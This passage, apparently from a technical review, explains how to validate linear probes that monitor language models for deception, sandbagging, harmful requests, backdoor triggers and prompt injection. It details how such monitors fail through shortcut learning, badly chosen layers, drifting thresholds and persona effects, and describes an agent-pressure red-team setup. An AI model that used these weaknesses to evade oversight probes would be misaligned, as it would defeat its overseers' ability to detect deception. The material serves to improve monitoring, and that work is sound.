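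Validation data of the wrong kind can also lead to a poor choice of layer, even with many examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a generic validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama-3.3-70B for two of the deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. At those layers, the probes separated lies from honest answers weakly or hardly at all in most tests. The paper keeps these results as controls and uses role-play data to choose later layers, 22 and 36, for its main comparison.

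Bajwa and Poesio chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, keeping both members of each contrasting pair in the same fold. The chosen layer's cross-validated score may be slightly too high, but the choice cannot inflate results on test data that was not used to make it.

### Two thousand deception probes

The contrasting prompts can matter far more than the layer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They built each probe by comparing activations on the same factual statements under an honest and a deceptive system prompt, as Bajwa and Poesio did in their deception study.

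The team wrote 57 pairs of system prompts with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sixteen pairs targeted types of deception from a psychological classification, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies. Seven were controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and 34 asked in different ways for honesty or dishonesty in general. The team also tried three layers, 12 collections of facts and five choices of which tokens to use, then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

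| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Collection of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options the team tried. On Gemma, the team tried layers 20, 25 and 31, which leaves out the first half of the model. Including early layers would probably increase the layer's share. The prompts varied much more, and if the sweep included the control pairs, some of the variation came from probes that no builder would expect to detect deception. The result also held on Llama, so it doesn't depend on one model, but that replication used the same kinds of options.

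Natarajan and colleagues then held the other choices fixed and looked for better prompts. They used ten deception datasets to compare their probes with one trained on the original prompts of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| How the team chose the probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
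| Best probe for each dataset, chosen on that dataset's own results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain of 0.032 is a reasonable estimate of what a builder could achieve, because the team didn't test the probe on the examples they used to choose it. They chose it on 150 examples, 50 from each of three datasets, and used none of the other seven datasets to make the choice.

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound because the team tested all the candidate probes on each dataset and reported the best result, which a builder can't do for new prompts without labels. Part of the gain reflects real differences between types of deception, and part is luck. Luck could matter considerably on the smallest dataset, AI Liar, which has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers. If 16 probes each had a true AUROC of 0.70 there, and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the formula above implies that the best result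 would overstate the true AUROC by about 0.07.

Luck is unlikely to explain the largest gain, which was on MASK questions about facts the model knows. AUROC on these questions rose from 0.374 with the original prompts to 0.697 with prompts about lying under pressure. This dataset accounts for 30% of the total gain, and the average gain on the other nine is 0.084.

The team ran two checks on whether the choice of probe carries over to new examples. In the first, they split each dataset in half at random, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other, ten times per dataset. The chosen probe ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and in the top three 67% of the time. The choice therefore carries over better than chance, but it often changes. The paper reports ranks instead of AUROCs for this check, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.108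 would remain on new examples. A builder would also need labelled examples from the new dataset to choose a probe this way.

For the second check, the researchers generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types of deception and tested whether the matching probe worked best on it. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with about three types expected by chance. It beat the original probe on 12 types. Some of the best results are weak evidence that matching helps, because many of the probes scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that they share a general signal of deception.

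Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a builder who knew the type of deception in advance could reach the ceiling. The synthetic data support a weaker claim, that matching the prompts to a known type often helps. They created those datasets from the same list of types as the probes, though with different wording, while real deception may fit several types or none. A direct test would assign one type to each of the ten real datasets before scoring any probe, then measure the gain from matching the prompts to that type.

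### When the best pooling rule depends on the format

The choice of tokens explained under 1% of the variation among those 2,000 probes, but which tokens a probe pools can matter much more when the format of the answers changes. In the independent test of Apollo's responses described earlier, probes fitted on role-play ranked sandbagging answers below non-sandbagging ones. The researcher then tested whether this reversed ranking depended on the answers' format and on which tokens the probe averaged.

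The original sandbagging responses contained reasoning followed by a multiple-choice answer. For the comparison, the researcher replaced each response with a fixed sentence that stated the same answer. One probe averaged over all the tokens in the response, and another averaged over only the last four. The researcher trained both probes on the role-play dialogues from the earlier test. The comparison used 912 responses and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

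| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher had chosen the four-token window on another Llama model and frozen the protocol before this test, so the result was not picked as the best of many attempts. Fixing an error in the code that formatted the training dialogues reduced the difference only to 0.395.

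A builder who compared the two rules on the original responses would choose the last four tokens, but one who compared them on the fixed sentences would choose the whole response. Even a very large sample in one format wouldn't reveal that the better rule depends on the format, because the difference isn't due to chance.

Format alone may not have caused the backwards ranking, because the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning on which a response's sandbagging label was based. The test also covered only one sentence and one model. Neither rule produced a usable detector, since both AUROCs on the fixed sentences were below 0.5.

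### A threshold set on a hundred harmless prompts

Even with everything else fixed, setting the alarm threshold adds error. A common way to aim for a 1% false positive rate is to score 100 harmless prompts and set the threshold at the highest score. A new harmless prompt from the same source is equally likely to hold any rank among the 101, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring highest and setting off an alarm.

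That 1% is an average over many possible samples of 100 prompts. The builder has only one sample, whose highest score may be unusually low. The false positive rate exceeds $x$ only if all 100 prompts happen to fall outside the top-scoring fraction $x$ of harmless prompts, which has probability

$$P(\text{false positive rate}>x)=(1-x)^{100}.$$

This gives a 37% chance that the rate exceeds 1% and a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%. The result holds for any continuous distribution of scores, as long as the prompts are independent.

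The effect on recall is larger. The next table shows calculated values for a detector with a separation of 3, whose recall would be 75% at a false positive rate of exactly 1%. In each row, recall has a 90% chance of falling within the range shown.

| Harmless prompts | Threshold | False positive rate exceeded with 5% chance | Range of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 3.0% | 39–87% |
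| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1.6% | 67–80% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 1.2% | 73–77% |

Two builders with the same detector and 100 harmless prompts each could therefore report very different recall because of a single score. Harmless prompts usually take little effort to collect, so this error is easier to reduce than most of the others.

Choosing the threshold that gives the best results, instead of one that meets a fixed false positive rate, makes recall look too high. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this for a questionnaire with fixed scoring, where the cutoff was the only choice. The researchers drew simulated samples from a large database and chose the best cutoff in each. Compared with a standard cutoff in the full database, recall looked 6.4 percentage points too high in samples of 100 people, 4.9 points in samples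 of 200 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. The share of people without depression whom the test correctly cleared was off by less than one point on average, probably because there were more people without depression than with it, which made that estimate steadier.

### What recalibration can restore

A larger sample doesn't help if its harmless prompts differ from those the detector will process in use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training, warns that collections of tidy instructions can differ greatly from real chatbot traffic. A threshold that gives 1% false positives on tidy instructions may give a very different rate on real traffic.

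*CyberCane* (2026) tested phishing filters for email with thresholds set for 1% false positives. When the legitimate mail came from a different source, the trained filters used for comparison exceeded that limit by 9 to 94 times. These filters take text rather than activations as input, but any detector with a fixed threshold can fail in the same way.

Recalibration means setting a new threshold using harmless prompts from the new source. Whether it restores recall depends on which scores have moved. In the calculated example below, the separation is again 3, the original threshold gives 1% false positives, and scores move by one standard deviation.

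| Change on new prompts | False positives, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall after recalibrating to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise | 9% | 95% | 75% |
| All scores fall | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Only harmless scores rise | 9% | 75% | 37% |
| Only true cases' scores fall | 1% | 37% | 37% |

When all scores move together, recalibration restores the original performance. When only the harmless scores rise, recall stays at 75% before recalibration, but false alarms become about nine times as common. Recalibrating removes most of those alarms but halves recall. A fall in only the harmful scores is the hardest change to notice, because the harmless scores and the false positive rate look normal while the detector misses most true cases.

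*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a case in which recalibration should help. Its detector identifies models with a hidden trigger by measuring how often a large model accepts the next words a smaller one proposes. On ordinary inputs, the average acceptance rate was 0.83 for mathematics problems but only 0.68 for news summaries, so one threshold wouldn't suit both. But triggered inputs averaged far below the ordinary range in all four domains tested. Even on news summaries, the hardest domain, AUROC was 0.874.

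*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite result for detectors of malicious instructions hidden in documents. Their AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.62, so harmful and harmless scores overlapped almost completely. Setting the threshold on the new harmless documents didn't help, and one detector still missed more than 98% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. As with the harmful-request probes of Wang and colleagues, only a better detector would help.

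An operator can often recalibrate without labels, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. If the threshold is set so that 1% of recent prompts cause an alarm, the false positive rate will be about 1%. This fails if harmful prompts are more common than expected. If they made up 2% of traffic in the example with a separation of 3, they would use up most of the permitted alarms, and the higher threshold needed to stay within the limit would reduce recall from 75% to about 46%.

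The operator also can't tell from unlabelled traffic whether the scores of true cases have changed. To measure recall after recalibration, the operator needs labelled true cases from the new source that weren't used to set the threshold.

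## Learning the wording and topic of the training prompts

Most of the errors described so far shrink as the builder collects more prompts of the same kind, but errors from shortcut learning don't. Shortcut learning happens when a probe picks up a pattern, such as a phrase, topic or writing style, that separates the true and harmless prompts in its fitting data but isn't the behaviour the builder wants to detect. More prompts with the same pattern only help the probe estimate the shortcut more precisely.

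### A phrase in every deceptive prompt

In an invented example, someone building a probe has a language model write 1,000 prompts that lead to deceptive answers and 1,000 that lead to honest ones. The phrase "keep the client happy" appears in all of the first set and none of the second. The phrase shifts activations by four standard deviations along one direction, and deception shifts them by two along a perpendicular direction.

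A difference of means combines both shifts and gives the phrase twice as much weight. The separation is $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}$, or about 4.5. The builder tests the probe on a random fifth of the prompts, held out from fitting, and finds a recall of 98% at a 1% false positive rate. But every deceptive prompt in the test set also contains the phrase, so the result doesn't distinguish the two signals. The builder can distinguish them by testing the probe on prompts by another writer.

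| Prompts | Contain the phrase | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, same writer | Yes | 98% |
| Honest, same writer | No | 1% |
| Deceptive, new writer | No | 8% |
| Honest, new writer | Yes | 89% |

A probe that used only the deception direction would catch 37% of deceptive prompts at the same false positive rate, whoever wrote them. The activations therefore contain a usable signal, but the phrase affects the score much more. Fitting on a million prompts by the same writer would leave the probe's direction unchanged. Putting the phrase into half of the prompts in each class would remove it from the difference of means. Recall on the builder's own test would then fall from 98% to 37%, even though the detector would be much better.

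Shortcuts in real datasets are usually harder to spot than a repeated phrase, and a dataset may contain several.

### What harmful-request probes respond to

Wang and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on held-out prompts but missed most harmful requests from other datasets. To find out why, they first trained a classifier that used no activations. It counted words and short runs of words and treated each as a separate piece of evidence. Its accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84% to 100%, with most results above 95%, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to separate these datasets.

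That doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, because two classifiers can solve an easy problem in different ways. But probes fitted on a model's first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words into a meaning, already had an accuracy of 94% to 98%.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent but kept the structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased these harmless requests to change their structure too. Each probe was trained on ordinary Alpaca instructions and the original harmful requests. The table shows how many of the harmless requests each probe flagged, calculated from the published accuracies.

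| Model | AdvBench, same structure | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, same structure | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes flagged most harmless requests that had the same structure as the harmful ones, but few that didn't. Other features also influenced the probes, since a probe that used only structure would have flagged nearly all the requests that shared it. Changing the type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma, logistic regression and a small neural network also flagged most of the harmless requests with that structure.

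The false alarm rates may be somewhat too high. Judging by the HarmBench figures, the team seems to have tested rewrites of all 200 or so prompts, including those used for fitting. Some rewrites were also odd. The team told GPT-4o to replace harmful words with innocent ones that look or sound similar, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

The experiment also lacks a fourth group, paraphrased harmful requests, so it explains false alarms better than missed attacks. The low recall on other harmful datasets suggests that a change of wording also causes missed attacks, but those datasets differ in topic as well.

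Single words also affected the probes. On innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), the probes had false positive rates of 40% to 80%.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The probes had missed information that the models could use in their answers.

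### Instructions and tags

A probe trained to detect deception can instead learn to detect the instruction to deceive. The honest and deceptive versions of Kumar's factual questions differed only in the system prompt. The Gemma models often failed to follow the deceptive prompt, and gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive.

If the probe detected false answers, it should have scored the failed attempts to lie as honest. Instead, it separated them from honest examples about as well as it separated the successful lies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 0.999 for the failed attempts and 0.998 for the lies, and on the 27-billion-parameter model it was 0.998 and 1.000. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt. The probe might still detect an intention to deceive, which would be useful for monitoring. But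 if it detects only the instruction, it will miss a model that deceives without being told to.

Apollo's post *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* similarly suggests that the team's probe may partly detect text on the topic of deception.

A 2026 audit of another probe shows how easily a researcher can misread a test for shortcuts. The probe was meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. In the test data, the model could infer this from one tag in the system prompt. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 with the tag and 0.50 without it, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed the score. The auditor concluded that the probe was tracking the prompt's text instead of a belief, but deleting the tag also removed the model's evidence that it was being monitored.

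The result doesn't settle that question, because deleting the tag also removes the model's reason to believe that someone is monitoring it. Even a probe that measured the belief perfectly would fall to 0.50. Giving the model the same information in different words would be more informative, since a probe that measured the belief would still work and one tied to the tag would not. The auditor's other test is better evidence against the probe. If the behaviour associated with monitoring depended on a belief represented in the probe's direction, removing that direction from the activations should have stopped the behaviour, but it did not.

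### When the model adopts a persona

Developers usually train probes while the model is in its default role of a helpful assistant. If a system prompt gives the model another role, the probe may score the same text differently.

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) used one-sentence system prompts to make models respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. In Llama 3.1 8B, it measured the positions of 9,493 common words along two directions, from bad to good and from conservative to liberal. With no system prompt, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" did (0.79).

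They then fitted truth and morality probes on uncontroversial data, without giving the model a persona. The truth data were true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles. The morality data were acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as calling in sick when ill, or when only pretending to be. When they applied these probes to controversial claims and actions, the scores slanted towards the politics of whichever persona the model had adopted.

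A shortcut in the statements used to fit an ordinary linear probe might explain its slant. That explanation is less likely for another probe that slanted the same way, because the team built it from the activations of hand-picked words such as "true", "accurate" and "mistaken". The persona seems to have changed how the model represented the claims, the idea of truth, or both.

A trait's direction may also shift with the persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that recomputing trait directions under different personas gave materially different directions for the same trait, such as assertiveness. These differences accompanied differences in how well probes worked.

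But a persona doesn't always have much effect on how a model represents truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters and scored false statements that the character would have believed, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model played the part convincingly. Prompting the model to play a character also changed its answers but had little effect on how it represented truth.

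Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of some false statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, by 0.28 and turned the truth direction by about 55 degrees (a cosine of 0.58). A probe fitted on the original model showed an equal or larger rise, so the rotation does not mean that the old probe stopped working. But after such training, a monitor would score some falsehoods as more truthful.

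The two persona studies tested very different statements and used activations from different tokens. Kozlowski and colleagues tested political controversies, on which a model may have no firm view outside a persona, and recorded activations at the last token before the model replies, where a persona has its greatest effect. Sturgeon and colleagues tested settled facts and recorded activations at the last token of the statement itself. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged over all tokens after the system prompt, the differences between personas shrank by about half, so a builder may be able to reduce persona effects by choosing which tokens to use.

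### Controls for shortcuts

The simplest control is a classifier that uses only the text. If it does about as well as the probe, the builder has no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues made this comparison on tasks about a model's written reasoning, such as predicting whether the model will stop reasoning soon. Their text-only method, TF-IDF, gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in one text and falls with its frequency across all texts. On new kinds of data, only TF-IDF and an attention probe scored significantly above chance across the seven main tasks.

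A classifier can use cues that people miss, so reading the training prompts is not enough to rule out a shortcut. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a workshop paper on the same set of tasks, reports that human reviewers often did no better than chance.

For a fair comparison with a probe, a text classifier must receive all the text that the model received. On Kumar's factual questions, a text-only classifier had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, while the probes scored almost 1. The classifier evidently received only the answers, while activations at the end of an answer also contain information about the prompt before it. The system prompts were the only designed difference between the two groups, so any classifier given them could have separated the groups perfectly. The gap in scores therefore does not prove that the probes detected something deeper than text.

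Another version of this control compares how well a language model judges the text with and without the probe's scores. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* (Parrack) found that adding the scores usually helped the judge detect deception. The exception was code with hidden backdoors, where the judge did better without the scores.

Minimal pairs are texts that match as closely as possible except in the behaviour being detected. Checkervarty used them to test probes for harmful replies. In three of the four test datasets, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that recognised only dangerous topics would have an AUROC of 0.5. Probes fitted on the largest sets averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 on these three datasets. In one of them, though, every harmless reply is a stock refusal, so a probe could do well by recognising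 refusals.

Probes can still use any consistent difference within the pairs as a shortcut. The paired instructions that Kumar and Bajwa and Poesio used removed the topic as a shortcut, but probes could still rely on the instruction.

When pairs aren't available, a builder can balance the data so that suspected shortcuts don't predict the label. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the longer a model's reasoning had run, the more likely it was to be near its end, so a classifier could partly succeed by measuring length. They built test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples within each 500-token band of length. They also balanced the examples from each prompt, so that recognising the prompt would not help.

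Shuffling the labels showed the role of luck in choosing among 200 useless traits, but it does not detect a shortcut, because it also breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels. In the invented example, a probe fitted on shuffled labels would perform at chance on held-out prompts, and the real probe would look excellent by comparison.

A better test is to shuffle the labels only among prompts that share the suspected shortcut. If the probe still beats the shuffled version within each group, it must also use something else. In the invented example the probe cannot beat the shuffled version, because every prompt with the phrase is deceptive and every prompt without it is honest. The builder would then know that no amount of this data can separate the phrase from the behaviour.

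Unrelated directions, such as the humour and formality directions Nghiem and colleagues tested, are also useful comparisons. For shortcuts, the most informative comparison is with a direction for the suspected cue. In the invented example, a direction for the phrase alone would reach 95% recall on the builder's own test, close to the probe's 98%. Random directions are a weaker control, because a probe that relies on a real shortcut will usually beat them.

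The monitoring probe's auditor also tested a direction for refusal, using harmful and harmless prompts that shared alarming words. The direction had an AUROC of 0.97, while simple text statistics reached only 0.59. Removing it from the activations cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only two percentage points. The direction is therefore unlikely to be tracking only alarming words, and the drop in refusals is unlikely to come from editing activations in general. The AUROC may be slightly too high, since the auditor chose the best of five layers using the same data that produced the score.

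### Adding styles to the fitting data

If a probe relies on style, the obvious remedy is to vary the style of the fitting data. Kumar first measured how much a change of style lowers probe performance, by testing probes fitted on plain factual answers while the model answered like a pirate, in slang, in verse or in one of five other styles. The mean AUROC fell from about 1 to 0.76 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter one. He attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

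He then added examples in four of the styles to the fitting data and tested on the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). Mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. But comparing these results with the first test overstates how much the extra styles helped.

| Test on the same four styles | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
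| No added styles, first test | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| No added styles, second test | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Four other styles added, second test | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The probes in the second test were already much better before the added styles had any effect. Kumar attributes the difference between the two tests to his move from layer 27 to layer 34 on the larger model. The fairest estimate of the styles' contribution is the gain within the second test, about 0.06 on both models. The paper's claim that narrow fitting data alone caused the larger model's collapse is therefore too strong, since the choice of layer seems to have mattered more.

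An AUROC gain of 0.06 is still valuable because, on the normal-curve assumption, going from 0.921 to 0.983 would raise recall at a 1% false positive rate from 37% to 75%. Sarcasm remained the hardest of the unseen styles, with an AUROC of about 0.93 on both models, which corresponds to a recall of a little over 40%.

### Which kinds of variety help

Prompts can vary in more than style. Checkervarty compared two prompts for having language models write data for fitting a probe. The general prompt contained a definition of the target and one example. The detailed prompt also contained a description of the kinds of conversation the probe would have to handle. The table gives the mean AUROC over four generating models, calculated from the published results.

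| Target | General, 80 conversations | General, 590 | Detailed, 80 | Detailed, 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful replies | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Following instructions | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For high-stakes situations, probes trained on 80 conversations of the right kinds did better than probes trained on 590 from the general prompt. For instruction-following, the two did about equally well. The description made little difference for harmful replies, where the general prompt already worked well. In one case, increasing the number of general conversations written by Llama-3.3-70B from 80 to 590 lowered AUROC on instruction-following from 0.78 to 0.71.

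These gains depend on knowing what prompts the detector will receive. Checkervarty wrote each description knowing how the test datasets were made, but an operator may know much less about future traffic.

Other ways of improving the data helped less. Filtering the generated conversations by wording or shape had no effect. Using language models to find conversations that fooled the probe, then adding these to the fitting data, raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of the resulting probes beat the one fitted to the best set from a general or detailed prompt.

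Detectors can perform better in a target domain when they are trained on varied examples from other domains than on a narrow set from the target domain. Ivanova and colleagues built two training sets of 46,160 examples each for predicting when a model would stop reasoning about mathematics. One came from 36 mathematics and logic prompts. The other contained no mathematics and drew on four sources, including chemistry questions and everyday moral dilemmas. On mathematics puzzles, both a text-only classifier and a probe on sparse-autoencoder features did better when trained on the second set. The team thinks the second set's diversity is the likely reason. The test had only 58 examples, so small differences could be due to chance.

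### A better concept or a wider range

When these remedies work, the probe may have started to measure the behaviour itself instead of relying on shortcuts. Or it may only have learned more cues, which cover the styles and situations in its new data but not unfamiliar ones.

A probe that does well on unseen styles may still be detecting something other than deception. In Kumar's experiment, every deceptive example, whatever its style, had a system prompt telling the model to lie. A probe could respond to that instruction instead of the pirate vocabulary and do well on every test. Kumar thinks this explanation more likely, because the probe could not tell successful lies from failed attempts. To rule it out, he suggests testing on natural deception, without a system prompt that requests it. The same problem would arise in the invented example if the builder rewrote every prompt in eight styles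 but left "keep the client happy" in all the deceptive ones.

Leaving a whole kind of conversation out of the fitting data is more revealing. Checkervarty did this for each test dataset and measured how much of the probe's total gain from fitting remained.

| Target | Gain remaining, synthetic fitting data | Gain remaining, real fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% |
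| Following instructions | about 67% | 51% |

The probe for high-stakes situations seems to have learned something common to medical notes, chatbot conversations and the other kinds of text in the test. This might be the stakes themselves or a closely related cue, such as the seriousness of the subject. An instruction-following probe, which needs examples of each kind of failure, may work more like several narrow detectors added together.

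Fitting a probe on a wider range of conversations would raise its recall on every kind they cover, whether or not it had learned the intended concept. That may satisfy an operator whose list of the probe's failures is nearly complete. But if the probe had not learned the concept, its recall would be lower on kinds of conversation that nobody had listed.

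## Designing a held-out test

When a detector misses cases on new prompts, the right fix depends on the cause. Adding training prompts helps if the probe has fitted noise, but does little if it has learned a phrase. To separate the causes, the builder can freeze the detector's direction, traits, layer, pooling rule and threshold, then score it on the four kinds of test data described at the start. Any change in recall then comes from the data.

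### Splitting the loss into parts

The recall values in this table are invented. The last two rows go beyond testing the frozen detector to further break down the loss of recall on the new dataset.

| Test data | Detector | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | Frozen | 1% | 96% |
| New responses to the same prompts | Frozen | 1% | 90% |
| New prompts of the same kind | Frozen | 1% | 61% |
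| New dataset | Frozen | 0.2% | 20% |
| New dataset | Frozen, except for a new threshold | 1% | 37% |
| New dataset | New probe fitted on that dataset | 1% | 50% |

Recall falls by 76 points in total, from 96% to 20%. Each step suggests a different problem:

- The probe loses 6 points on new responses because it fitted accidents of individual responses. More responses to each prompt would help.
- It loses another 29 points on new prompts because the fit, or the builder's choices, suited the original prompts too closely. More prompts, a stronger penalty or fewer choices would help. The detector's optimism is the sum of these two losses, 35 points.
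- Of the 41 points lost on the new dataset, 17 come back when the builder resets the threshold.
- A new probe recovers another 13, so the activations contain a signal that the original direction misses. The original probe may have learned a shortcut.
- The last 11 points are missing even for a probe fitted on the new dataset. Its cases may be harder to detect, or the new probe may have had too few examples.

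The builder has to score the new probe on prompts it was not fitted on, or its 50% figure will be too high. With 100 true cases in each test, a drop of 6 points could easily be due to chance, but a drop of 29 points could not.

AUROC can stay high even when recall drops. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied probes that recognise which demographic group a sentence mentions. They fitted probes first on sentences made from fixed patterns and then on paraphrases written by a language model. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell only from 1.000 on the fixed patterns to 0.984 on the paraphrases, but the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8. Under the normal-curve assumption, recall at a 1% false positive rate would fall from about 100% to about 68%.

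Many published tests cover only part of the sequence. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies of harmful-request probes mainly tested on prompts from the same sources as the fitting data. In the invented example, such a test would show a recall of 61% but not the further fall to 20%.

### Keeping related responses together

A test set with many responses can contain very little independent evidence. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give an approximate formula for the number of independent responses that would carry the same information:

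$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $m$ is the number per prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With 20 prompts, 50 responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 responses provide about as much information as 39 independent ones.

Collecting more responses to the same prompts hardly helps. Ten per prompt would count as 36 independent responses, and even an unlimited number would count as only 40. One response to each of 200 different prompts would count as 200. Builders rarely know how correlated responses to the same prompt are, so Baygin and colleagues advise treating the number of groups, here prompts, as the main measure of sample size.

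A grouped split puts all responses to a prompt in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe may recognise a prompt from training and repeat the label it learned. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 30 people, each with 20 short recordings of brain activity. A classifier scores 97.0% when recordings from the same person appear in both training and test data, but 71.0% when each person is held out in turn. Repeating the ungrouped split many times would produce similar scores, so the inflated result would look reliable.

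How to group examples depends on what will be new when the detector is in use. If the detector will see new prompts, each prompt in the dataset should stay in the same group as its paraphrases, its translations and the other member of any contrasting pair. Hai and Li built their sentences by combining professions, traits and activities with sentence patterns, and substituted different demographic groups into each combination. They put all versions of the same combination in one fold. But if a detector will only monitor new responses to a fixed list of prompts, it is correct to test it on those prompts.

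### Nested cross-validation, step by step

A builder with few labelled prompts may not be able to set aside a large test set. Nested cross-validation uses every prompt for testing once, without letting it influence the detector that scores it. With 200 prompts, the builder might proceed as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds of 40, keeping related prompts together, and set one fold aside.
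2. Divide the other 160 prompts into four inner folds of 40, again by group.
3. For each layer and each number of traits under consideration, build a detector on three inner folds and score the fourth. Repeat until each inner fold has been the fourth. Each time, use only the 120 building prompts to scale the activations, rank the traits and fit the weights.
4. Choose the layer and number of traits with the best average score. Set the alarm threshold using the scores that harmless prompts received while they were left out.
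5. Rebuild the detector on all 160 prompts with the chosen settings, scaling the activations and ranking the traits afresh. Run it once on the 40 prompts from step 1 and record the alarms.
6. Repeat the process with each of the other outer folds set aside, then calculate recall and the false positive rate over all 200 prompts.

Scaling belongs inside the cross-validation loop even though it uses no labels. If the builder calculates the mean and spread of each activation dimension from all 200 prompts, the test prompts affect the detector. Baygin and colleagues say this effect may be small in a large, uniform sample but can matter when folds are small or the data shift.

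With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $C$ configurations, the procedure requires $K_o(K_iC+1)$ fits. The earlier search over 1,920 configurations would need 38,405 fits with five outer and four inner folds. But linear probes are quick to fit, and the language model has to process each text only once because the activations do not change between fits.

The selection procedure may pick different layers and traits in each of the five outer folds, so the resulting recall describes the whole procedure rather than any single detector. The builder makes the final detector by running the same procedure on all 200 prompts. The nested recall usually slightly underestimates this detector's recall, because each tested version was trained on only 160 prompts. Nesting adds little if the builder fixed every choice in advance or has a large, unused test set.

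Nested cross-validation can't detect a shortcut that all 200 prompts share. The builder has to hold out a whole kind of prompt to detect it.

### Leaving out a whole scenario

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested probes on conversations between two AI agents. One agent had a secret, such as a password for deploying software, and a rule never to share it. The other pressed it for the secret over as many as 20 rounds. Before each output from the first agent, the probe had to predict from the activation at the last token of the input whether that output would reveal the secret.

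Raghav used six scenarios, each with a different kind of secret. Raghav fitted a probe on five, tested it on the sixth and repeated this for all six. Some episodes were variants of each other or branched from the same history. If any of a group of related episodes belonged to the held-out scenario, Raghav removed the whole group from training. To choose among 17 layers, Raghav held out one of the five training scenarios, so the sixth had no influence on the choice.

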